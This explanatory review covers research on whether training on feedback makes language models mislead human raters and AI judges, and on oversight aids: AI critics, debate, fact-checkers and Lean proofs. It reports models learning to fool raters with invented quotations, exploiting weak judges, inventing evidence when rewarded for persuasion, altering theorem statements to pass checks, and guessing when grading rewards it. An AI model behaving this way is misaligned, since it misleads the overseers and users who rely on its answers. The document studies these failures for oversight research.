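Chandna and colleagues then gave both the language model and the reward model the full stories. These didn't fit in Llama 2, the original language model, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also told the language model to reason before choosing an answer and rewrote the reward model's instructions.

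With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. Their appendix gives the rise as 36% to 70%, and they don't explain the different starting figure. Both final figures are far above the 50% or so expected from guessing between two options. The 36% is below it, probably because it includes responses with no usable answer. The model sometimes ran out of space before giving one, so part of the rise from 36% probably came from learning to finish.

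Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and instructions with the original shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They attribute the original decline "entirely" to the missing information, but their own test contradicts this, because the decline disappeared while the information was still missing. The new model or the new instructions must have contributed, but they didn't test the two separately.

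One change that might have made a particular difference was telling the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't appear word for word in the story. Human raters working quickly don't usually get such a warning, and the original model had misled them partly with invented quotations.

The critics repaired only one of the three settings and didn't ask people to judge the answers. Their result shows that the model became more accurate, but not whether its remaining errors became easier or harder to spot.

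The repaired training could make wrong answers harder to detect and still lead the model to mislead people less often, because fewer answers would be wrong. Suppose people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before this training and 70.2% afterwards, as they did in the original experiment with the general reward. Out of 100 answers, 51 would be wrong before training, and people would accept about 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong, and people would accept about 20.

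### Was the training realistic?

In a reply to the critique, the original researchers said that popular software for reinforcement learning often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, even if the largest AI developers can. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

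Withholding the story entirely is a poor way to simulate a hurried reader. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only three minutes, and before the reinforcement learning they still declined to accept more than half of the wrong answers. A reward model trained on judgements like theirs, with access to the story, could have learned to penalize some of those errors. Training with raters who lack information they need is still worth studying, because raters are often in that position, as in the earlier example of the surveyor's report.

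The limit on the language model's input is harder to defend, because Llama 2 could process about 4,000 tokens and the researchers could have supplied much more of each story. A developer with a tight budget might set the same limit by accident, but would probably want to fix it after discovering that it made most of the questions unanswerable.

The critics accept that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. They doubt the experiment shows much about how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

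### What the human verdicts still show

The missing stories affected what the reading model learned, but the people judging its answers had the full passages, so their verdicts are still good evidence of how often people miss errors when they are in a hurry. Even before reinforcement learning, they accepted 41–47% of wrong reading answers. The reading model had learned to write arguments from earlier research on debate, so its answers may have been more one-sided than a typical chatbot's.

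People did find these particular models' errors harder to spot after training. For the reading task, nobody knows how much of this effect would remain if the models had received the full stories. The critique weakens the programming result less, but that result shows the effect of rewarding programs for passing easy tests, not of training directly on people's ratings.

A better test would train a model with all the relevant information, then ask people to judge the answers it still got wrong. No one seems to have published a repeat of Wen and colleagues' human experiment with these corrections. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment rated a misleading chatbot as highly as a more useful one, but they couldn't see the product information either.

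### Can it happen when nothing is missing?

Experiments with AI judges suggest that a model can learn to exploit a judge that can see the whole question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model read each problem and solution, and the Google model's reward depended on whether the smaller model judged the final answer correct.

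The trained model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge increasingly accepted wrong answers. The judge had the full question but could solve only about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it resembled a rater who doesn't know the subject well enough. However, no people judged the answers, and people may not be fooled by the same things.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models more directly for persuasion. Small models played prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They received a fixed list of evidence and earned reward for making a simulated juror more confident that the defendant was guilty. When the juror started out sceptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

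The prosecutors were given the evidence, so gaps in their instructions don't explain why they invented claims. But this training rewarded only persuasion, while most human feedback also rewards other qualities. The invented claims didn't become subtler during training. When Wei and colleagues used models to check whether particular claims were true, the models identified false claims from later in training more easily.

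More conventional training also provides some evidence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) followed two small open models through several stages of training, scoring how well the justifications for their answers helped to reveal whether the answers were right. For one model, the score for a group of wrong answers to school maths problems fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after training on preferences, which suggests that the justifications had become more convincing. However, the overall scores changed little during training.

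### Right answers that are hard to check

Training can make answers harder for people to judge even when it rewards only correctness. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained an OpenAI model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for reaching the right final answer. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.

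The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge each solution within 45 seconds, without a calculator or scratch paper, and analyzed 15,983 verdicts. The contractors became slower and less accurate as the model received more of this training, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve.

The two experiments measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that rewarding correctness had fewer side effects. Wen and colleagues reported how often people accepted wrong answers, while Kirchner and colleagues reported people's overall accuracy, which also falls when they reject right ones. Someone might reasonably reject a garbled solution even if its final answer was right. Kirchner and colleagues' contractors also had much less time.

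Kirchner and colleagues found they could preserve readability by rewarding it indirectly. They trained a smaller model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then rewarded the larger model for producing right solutions that the smaller one accepted. To make the smaller model harder to fool, they trained the larger model to write convincing wrong solutions and used these to train the smaller model in later rounds.

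By the end of training, people could judge the larger model's honest solutions as accurately as those it had written beforehand. The model also solved substantially more problems than before training, though fewer than the version rewarded only for right answers. The deliberately wrong solutions seemed to become harder to detect over the same rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study with only ten people. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their verdicts.

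## Do AI critics, debate and evidence tools help people catch errors?

A language model can help a rater by pointing out possible mistakes in an answer, arguing against it, or looking up evidence about it. Each kind of help has improved people's judgements in some experiments and made little difference in others. The help can also be wrong, so a rater who accepts it without checking is just trusting the model that reviewed the answer instead of the model that wrote it.

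### Critics that list possible flaws

A critic is a model that reads an answer and lists what might be wrong with it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticize summaries of one aspect of a text, such as where a story takes place. Raters wrote down as many flaws as they could find in each summary, reading as much of the original text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, with the ones it scored as most helpful at the top, and could adopt any with a click.

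The researchers had people write some summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, so that they would know what error raters should find. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Each figure has a standard error of five percentage points, so the improvement probably isn't due to chance. Even with the critiques, raters missed more than half of the planted flaws.

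The share of false alarms hardly changed. The people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of the flaws that raters reported with help to be valid, compared with 73% without help. But raters reported more flaws with help, so the number of false alarms also rose. The number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the averages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

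Most of the flaws that raters reported with help came from the model. These raters reported about 50% more flaws than unaided raters. They adopted about as many from the model as unaided raters found by themselves, and contributed only about half as many of their own. They may not have needed to write down flaws that were already on the model's list, or they may have searched less carefully because they had the list.

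Many of the model's critiques were about something the summary had left out. People can't easily notice such gaps without reading the source, which the model had in full. A critic might catch paltering in the same way if it has the facts that an answer omits, but if it sees only the finished answer, it is no better placed than the rater to do so.

AI critics may also fail to explain flaws they can detect. In further tests, Saunders and colleagues' models sometimes detected poor answers without pointing out what was wrong with them, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

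### Bugs found and bugs invented

Two years later OpenAI tried the same approach on computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT as follows:

1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written, inserted subtle bugs and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
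2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The contractors rated each critique on whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it raised trivial or imaginary ones.
3. The researchers used the contractors' overall ratings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.
4. For each new piece of code, a search procedure generated 28 critiques and picked one by its score and the number of problems it listed.

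CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience programming in Python, spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. Some contractors also didn't know the software libraries involved, and some bugs were hard to find.

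One example shows both a benefit and a drawback of AI critics. Someone asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", which would also allow files in a folder named "/safedir-old". CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also complained that the function could only read files and not write to them, although nobody had asked for that.

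A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs, but it also raises more trivial and imaginary ones. CriticGPT raised fewer of these than ChatGPT did, but many more than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review and edited it wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so their main contribution was to remove some of its mistakes. They still raised more false alarms than contractors working alone.

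OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often other contractors, comparing reviews without knowing who had written them, rated the assisted review higher, with ties counting as half. The figure would have been 50% if the help had made no difference, and it doesn't measure the share of errors people detected.

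McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating 6% of the time.

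The comparison is not quite fair because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If the critic had reported problems in a quarter of all answers, the 24% would amount to 6% of the total, no more than people found without help. There were also no gold labels, so some reviewers may have accepted incorrect complaints. Still, a critic could save time by directing people to the answers most worth rechecking.

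The test closest to how raters produce training data gave a disappointing result. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one of which passed its tests and one of which failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their choices. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was too weak for these problems. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution, and a single critique often couldn't identify what was wrong with a failed one. (They used an early version of the critic, without the search procedure.)

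### Two advisers who disagree

A rater who reads a critique still has to decide whether it is right. Debate is meant to make this easier by giving an opponent a reason to rebut the critique. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. If it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, the system arguing for the correct answer should usually win.

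The early experiments used people as debaters and found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers produced one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer to each question about a long text. The arguments didn't make judges more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers hired professional writers to add a rebuttal to each argument and again found no benefit.

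The judges in this second experiment could read the text for up to five minutes, and saw the extracts that each side had quoted. With only the text and extracts, they chose the right answer 75% of the time and the wrong one 17% of the time, and abstained on the rest. When they could also read the arguments and rebuttals, they did slightly worse, choosing the right answer 72% of the time and the wrong one 21% of the time, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

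Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judges. In each debate, two debaters who had read the story could quote short passages from it. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Software showed the judge which quotations really appeared in the story. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

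The researchers compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of sessions with one adviser. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. The participants took turns as judges and debaters, and some were on the research team, so they were probably more careful than ordinary raters.

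Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a similar benefit with AI debaters. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo argued for three rounds, and software again checked their quotations. At each turn the model produced 16 arguments, and the researchers used the one that another model rated most persuasive. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how much the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions.

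| Study | Debaters | Could judges read the text? | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | People | Yes, for up to five minutes | 75% with quoted extracts | 72% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | No | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | 80% with one adviser | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | No | 60% with no help, 78% with one adviser | 88% |

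### Why debate worked in some experiments

Hiding the text probably explains much of the difference. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the text and the most relevant extracts, so the arguments could add only interpretation. The other judges had only what the debaters told them, and almost any reliable information would have helped them do better than guessing.

But debate also beat a single adviser who could quote from the same story, even though Michael and colleagues' debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for single advisers. A dishonest adviser can quote genuine sentences and leave out the ones that matter, which is a form of paltering. In about half of the sessions where a judge with one adviser chose wrongly, the adviser was dishonest and the judge never got the key evidence out of them. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence without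 waiting for the judge to ask.

Checked quotations matter because the judge can't otherwise tell real evidence from invented. Raters in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment accepted a made-up quotation even though they had the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without the checking software, a dishonest debater could make up a different story. When they replaced the human judges with AI models, accuracy fell if debaters could only argue and was highest if they could only quote.

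Being able to ask questions seems to matter less. Khan and colleagues found that people who read a finished transcript were just as accurate as those who could question the debaters. An extra round doesn't always help either. Parrish and colleagues' judges were right 73% of the time after the opening arguments and 72% after the rebuttals. But they could read the text, and a rebuttal may matter more to a judge who can't. A quarter of the wrong decisions in Michael and colleagues' human debates came after a single round, before either side could reply to the other. (There were only about 24 wrong decisions, so this is around six debates.)

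The results also depend on how well the dishonest side argues. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers in 2023. When it was the only adviser, Michael and colleagues' judges weren't fooled 87% of the time, so an opponent could add little. *NYU Code Debates Update Postmortem* describes two small pilots in which people who couldn't program judged what a short program would output. In one, an adviser had to defend the claim that "Hello world" contains a sentence starting with the word "I". It called the program's logic "metaphorical", and the judge wasn't fooled. The researchers dropped the project because they could only test debate with dishonest advisers who would fool judges if no one argued against them.

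### When people already have an opinion

A rater may already believe a false answer, unlike judges of a fictional story, who start with no opinion about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. About half of the participants held a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text to quote, and then chose again.

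Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while a conversation with a single adviser left it at about 50%. The debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so its accuracy would have risen by nine points even if the debate had confused people into answering at random. Judging from the percentages, this group had about 90 people, which is too few to establish that 58% is better than chance.

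Combining people's answers after a debate, with more weight for confident ones, gave the right verdict 65% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. People who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. Khan and colleagues also found that more confident judges were more accurate. Their judges were at least 75% confident in roughly two-thirds of decisions, and 94% of those decisions were right.

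*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller improvement for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, to about 70%, and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

A weakness of almost all these comparisons is that the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, because the researchers assign it an answer at random. This is a reasonable way to imitate an assistant that can't be trusted, but most assistants argue for their best guess. If such an assistant is right 90% of the time, a person who always agrees with it will be too.

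*Confirmation bias* used this tougher comparison, letting people in the control group openly consult a modern model. Across two studies, more elaborate forms of help did no better overall. As of July 2025, the researchers knew of no published experiment with human judges and a leading model in which debate or a similar method had beaten open consultation.

### Showing the evidence or the verdict

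Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind showed in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people and an AI can do better together than the AI does alone. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

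The researchers tested the AI on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, and treated verdicts from especially careful human raters as correct. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and a majority of people were right on 71.3%. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

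They then gave different groups of people different parts of the AI's report. The table covers the same 280 sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
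| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Following an assistant's wrong advice when one would have done better alone is called over-reliance. The selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A quotation can be accurate and relevant even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, so a reader can reach a different one.

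Jain and colleagues note a similar result from a 2023 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people followed convincingly wrong AI explanations, but retrieved passages didn't cause the same problem. Explaining both sides reduced over-reliance but also made people ignore good advice more often. The pair of opposing reports in Jain and colleagues' experiment, which resembles a one-round debate, may have had the same effect. It neither helped nor harmed, and people may have disregarded it.

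These accuracy figures combine two kinds of mistake, accepting a false sentence and rejecting a true one, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from catching false sentences.

### When an average hides over-reliance

Showing the verdict can look like a success if the assistant is usually right. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right. Since it was right 60.5% of the time, a drop of 22.5 points on the other sentences would have cancelled this out:

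0.605 × 14.7 ≈ 0.395 × 22.5

If the same gain and loss applied to an assistant that was right 88% of the time, people's average accuracy would rise by about ten points (0.88 × 14.7 − 0.12 × 22.5 ≈ 10.2). But people would be much worse at catching the assistant's mistakes, and catching those is the main reason to have a person check as well. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this loss and want to show the verdict to every rater.

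Researchers therefore have to identify cases where the help is wrong to tell whether it gave raters information or only changed their trust. Liang and colleagues couldn't do this in their test of agreement with an AI judge on paltering, because they had no gold labels. Saunders and colleagues' planted flaws are better evidence because there was an independent record of what raters should have found. Contractors also deleted some of the imaginary bugs CriticGPT reported, so they were clearly not just copying its output.

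AI help seems to be much more useful when the rater can easily check it. A verdict or a confidence score gives the rater nothing to check, but a programmer can test whether code lets through a file in "/safedir-old", and a judge can rely on a quotation that software has matched to the text.

### Help that stops helping

The best form of help can change as people gain experience. Jain and colleagues ran a later round with the same pool of participants, who had by then practised fact-checking. The participants' unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full report with its verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Some of the weaker participants may have dropped out between rounds, so practice might not explain all of the improvement.

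Before that round, showing people quotations had produced the best combined result. Several people judged each uncertain sentence with the quotations, and their majority verdict was correct for 84.5% of these sentences. Combining those verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

Combining human and AI judgments only works when people and AI make different mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this combination on a wider range of tasks and gained just 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone. People were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could have gained at most 8.9 points. A real method has to identify those items without knowing the answers.

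### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write answers that people can check without an assistant. Kirchner and colleagues did this with maths solutions, but their model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

Losing some accuracy may be worthwhile if people catch more of the remaining errors. Suppose one model is right on 90 of 100 problems, but people catch only 30% of its errors, so they accept seven wrong answers. Another is right on 85, but its solutions are clear enough that people catch 70% of its errors and accept only four or five wrong answers. The first model would still be better for someone who needs as many right answers as possible and has another way to test them.

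Clear writing helps raters most when the error is in the answer itself, such as a faulty step in a calculation. It helps much less when they have to look something up, as with the reply that was perfectly clear but left out the house's sinking foundations.

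## Do automatic judges and checkers do better than people?

Automatic checkers can review far more answers than human raters can, and they don't get tired. The main kinds are language models that act as judges, programs that look up claims, and tests or formal proofs that a computer can run. Formal proofs are the most reliable, but they work only when someone can state the question exactly. An AI judge can grade almost anything, but it has many of the same weaknesses as a human rater.

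### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model given a question, an answer and grading instructions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites early research in which strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. But a judge that agrees with people can also make the same mistakes they do. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases that researchers had found in AI judges, such as favoring long answers, deferring to authority, preferring attractive presentation and overlooking fallacies.

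AI judges do much better when they have the right answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared how an AI judge and two of the paper's authors graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that the people marked as wrong, and rejected 15% of those they marked as right. The 3% false positive rate is far lower than most of the human rates in earlier sections. But the two people also had the official answers, and they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.88) without being legal specialists, so the answer key may have mattered more than whether a person or a model graded the answers.

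A reference answer helps less with long reasoning. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded other models' written answers to a Polish legal exam. It had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave higher scores than the human examiners and overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses they found. Its marks for style and language were close to theirs.

A newer judge, GPT-5.4, also scored answers higher than human raters did. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), both used a scale from 0 to 2 to score a small model's answers to students' questions about policies. The judge's average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from the raters, and the two agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.14). They agreed more (0.40) about whether answers stuck to the supplied documents, which the judge could see.

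A judge also seems to need more skill than the model it grades. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B choose between its own revisions of damaged answers when only one revision had fixed the problem. It picked the right one 68% of the time, while the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 81% of the time.

Repeating the grading doesn't reveal such mistakes. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose scores were very consistent but correlated only weakly with human ratings. Judges also tend to favor text they wrote themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that this bias could distort a comparison between models even if the judge usually agrees with doctors.

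### Looking up each claim

A fact-checking program can compare an answer with outside evidence. One example from 2024 is SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. As *CREDENCE* (2026) explains, it works in three steps:

1. It splits a long answer into "atomic facts", which are short claims that it can check separately.
2. It searches Google for evidence about each claim.
3. It rates each claim individually.

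Suppose an answer states that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and links the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. The program would check the date and the location separately, and the search results should show that the date is wrong. The answer's confident tone can't change those results, though it might influence the model that interprets them.

Automatic checkers can be more accurate than people. The Google DeepMind fact-checker described in the previous section did better than individual people overall, but not on the sentences where its confidence was low.

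An answer's overall score depends partly on how the program splits it into claims. An answer with one false claim scores 75% when split into four claims and 90% when split into ten. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that splitting can also change what an answer means. For example, "Every trial found that the drug works" could become "Trials found that the drug works". The second claim might be true even if several trials found no effect.

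*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no rule guaranteeing that splitting a claim preserves its truth. The survey reports better results for claims that a computer can check by calculation. The program VeriFin compares financial claims with filed data and uses a logic solver to test whether the numbers fit. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted 6 to 92.

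### Why fact-checkers miss paltering

A program that checks an answer claim by claim misses important omissions, just as a rater who checks every sentence does. The answer about the house with sinking foundations would get a perfect score, because its claims about the roof and the wiring are both true. Giving the program the surveyor's report wouldn't help if it used the report only to confirm those two claims.

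*SoK* explains that a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. Splitting an answer into separate claims can make this harder to see, since the false impression may come from reading them together. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) restores some of the lost context by comparing each piece of evidence with the full original claim. But its method doesn't solve the problem of half-truths, where the evidence supports a claim but some hidden fact undermines it.

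To catch paltering, a program would have to predict what a reader will conclude from the answer and check whether the full evidence supports that conclusion. This is closer to what AI judges are used for, but the judge in the *Machine Bullshit* study often disagreed with the human majority about paltering.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Tests are a more objective way to check a computer program, but they cover only the cases someone included. Wen and colleagues' models produced wrong programs that passed the few tests people tried. A formal proof can cover every case.

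A person or an AI writes a formal proof by breaking an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the aim as removing "expertise and persuasion" from the process. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, accepts a step only if it follows from what came before, whereas a human judge might accept a doubtful step because the surrounding argument sounds convincing.

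Computer proof checkers can verify arguments that few people would have time to read. Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes runs to more than 500 pages. A formal version passed the computer's checks in November 2026. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a result that spans tens of thousands of pages.

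In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of new results from an internal model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Readers can know that the conclusions of those Lean proofs follow without checking them line by line, which isn't true of ordinary written proofs. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others within days. The three withdrawn papers had a sign error, and none came with Lean code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes.

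People who rely on Lean still have to trust it, and Xena, a blog about Lean, mentions a past bug in Lean's checker. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" for anyone who hasn't studied the proof. Readers may also want to understand why a result is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced further results later that month, calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organize groups to study them.

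### Does the formal statement mean the right thing?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but this "does not say that the statement means what you think it means", as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor write in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Lean can therefore accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, which is much like a literal answer that misses the asker's intent.

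Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A plausible Lean version applies this to all "natural numbers", but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A version that covered only exponents divisible by 4 would be more misleading, because it is true and much easier to prove. Lean would accept the proof even though most of the theorem was missing.

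Some of OpenAI's Lean code also covered less than the accompanying paper. Xena reports that, for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who heard only that a paper came with a Lean proof could easily have assumed that the proof covered the whole paper.

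Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI translations into Lean change the meaning. They had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but only 57.7% also passed two AI judges that compared them with the originals. Three human reviewers examined the 67 translations that Lean accepted but the judges rejected. By majority vote, they found that 54 were mistranslations and 13 were faithful.

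Letting the agent read Lean's error messages and try again greatly increased the number of translations that Lean accepted. Nearly half of this gain disappeared when the judges checked whether the translations kept the original meaning. Changing the theorem can be an easy way to remove an error message, so Lean can accept a translation that isn't what the user wanted, much as a rater can approve a wrong answer.

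The AI judges were fairly good at catching these mistranslations. An expert reviewed 70 translations that both judges had accepted and confirmed 67. If the same rate applied to all 131 accepted translations, about six mistranslations would have got through, and the judges would have caught roughly nine in ten. The judges caught only four of the six well-formed mistranslations by another system, Aristotle, but six cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Human reviewers also disagreed about some of Aristotle's translations. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 76% to 91% of them, depending on the pair.

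Even a finished proof that passes a machine check can prove something different from what the original paper claims. For *Paper2Lean* (2026), four experts compared results that had passed Lean's checks with the papers they came from. Most of the formal statements were faithful, but 21 differed in meaning.

Checking a statement is usually much quicker than checking its proof, but not always. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are among the most complicated. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A mistake in a definition could easily have made the statement false, as the zeros did in the Fermat example.

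### Tasks with no automatic check

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement to prove. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. AI has improved rapidly where success is easy to verify, but in one of their group's open-ended tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced.

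Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes similar results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The training method may explain part of this gap. Reinforcement learning works well for maths and code because a computer can check the results and supply a reliable reward. For advice about a house or an investment, developers still have to rely on raters or AI judges, so their mistakes affect the reward.

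### When scoring rewards a guess

Even a grader that catches every wrong answer can encourage a model to be confidently wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know" on these tests and a right guess scores higher, so a model that is unsure gets a better score on average by guessing.

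Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. For the other 40, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets ten right. An automatic grader that counts only correct answers gives the first model 60 and the second 70, even though the second also gave 30 false answers. Human raters can also reward guessing when they prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. They may do so because they miss the error, whereas the automatic grader detects the error but scores it the same as "I don't know".

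Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

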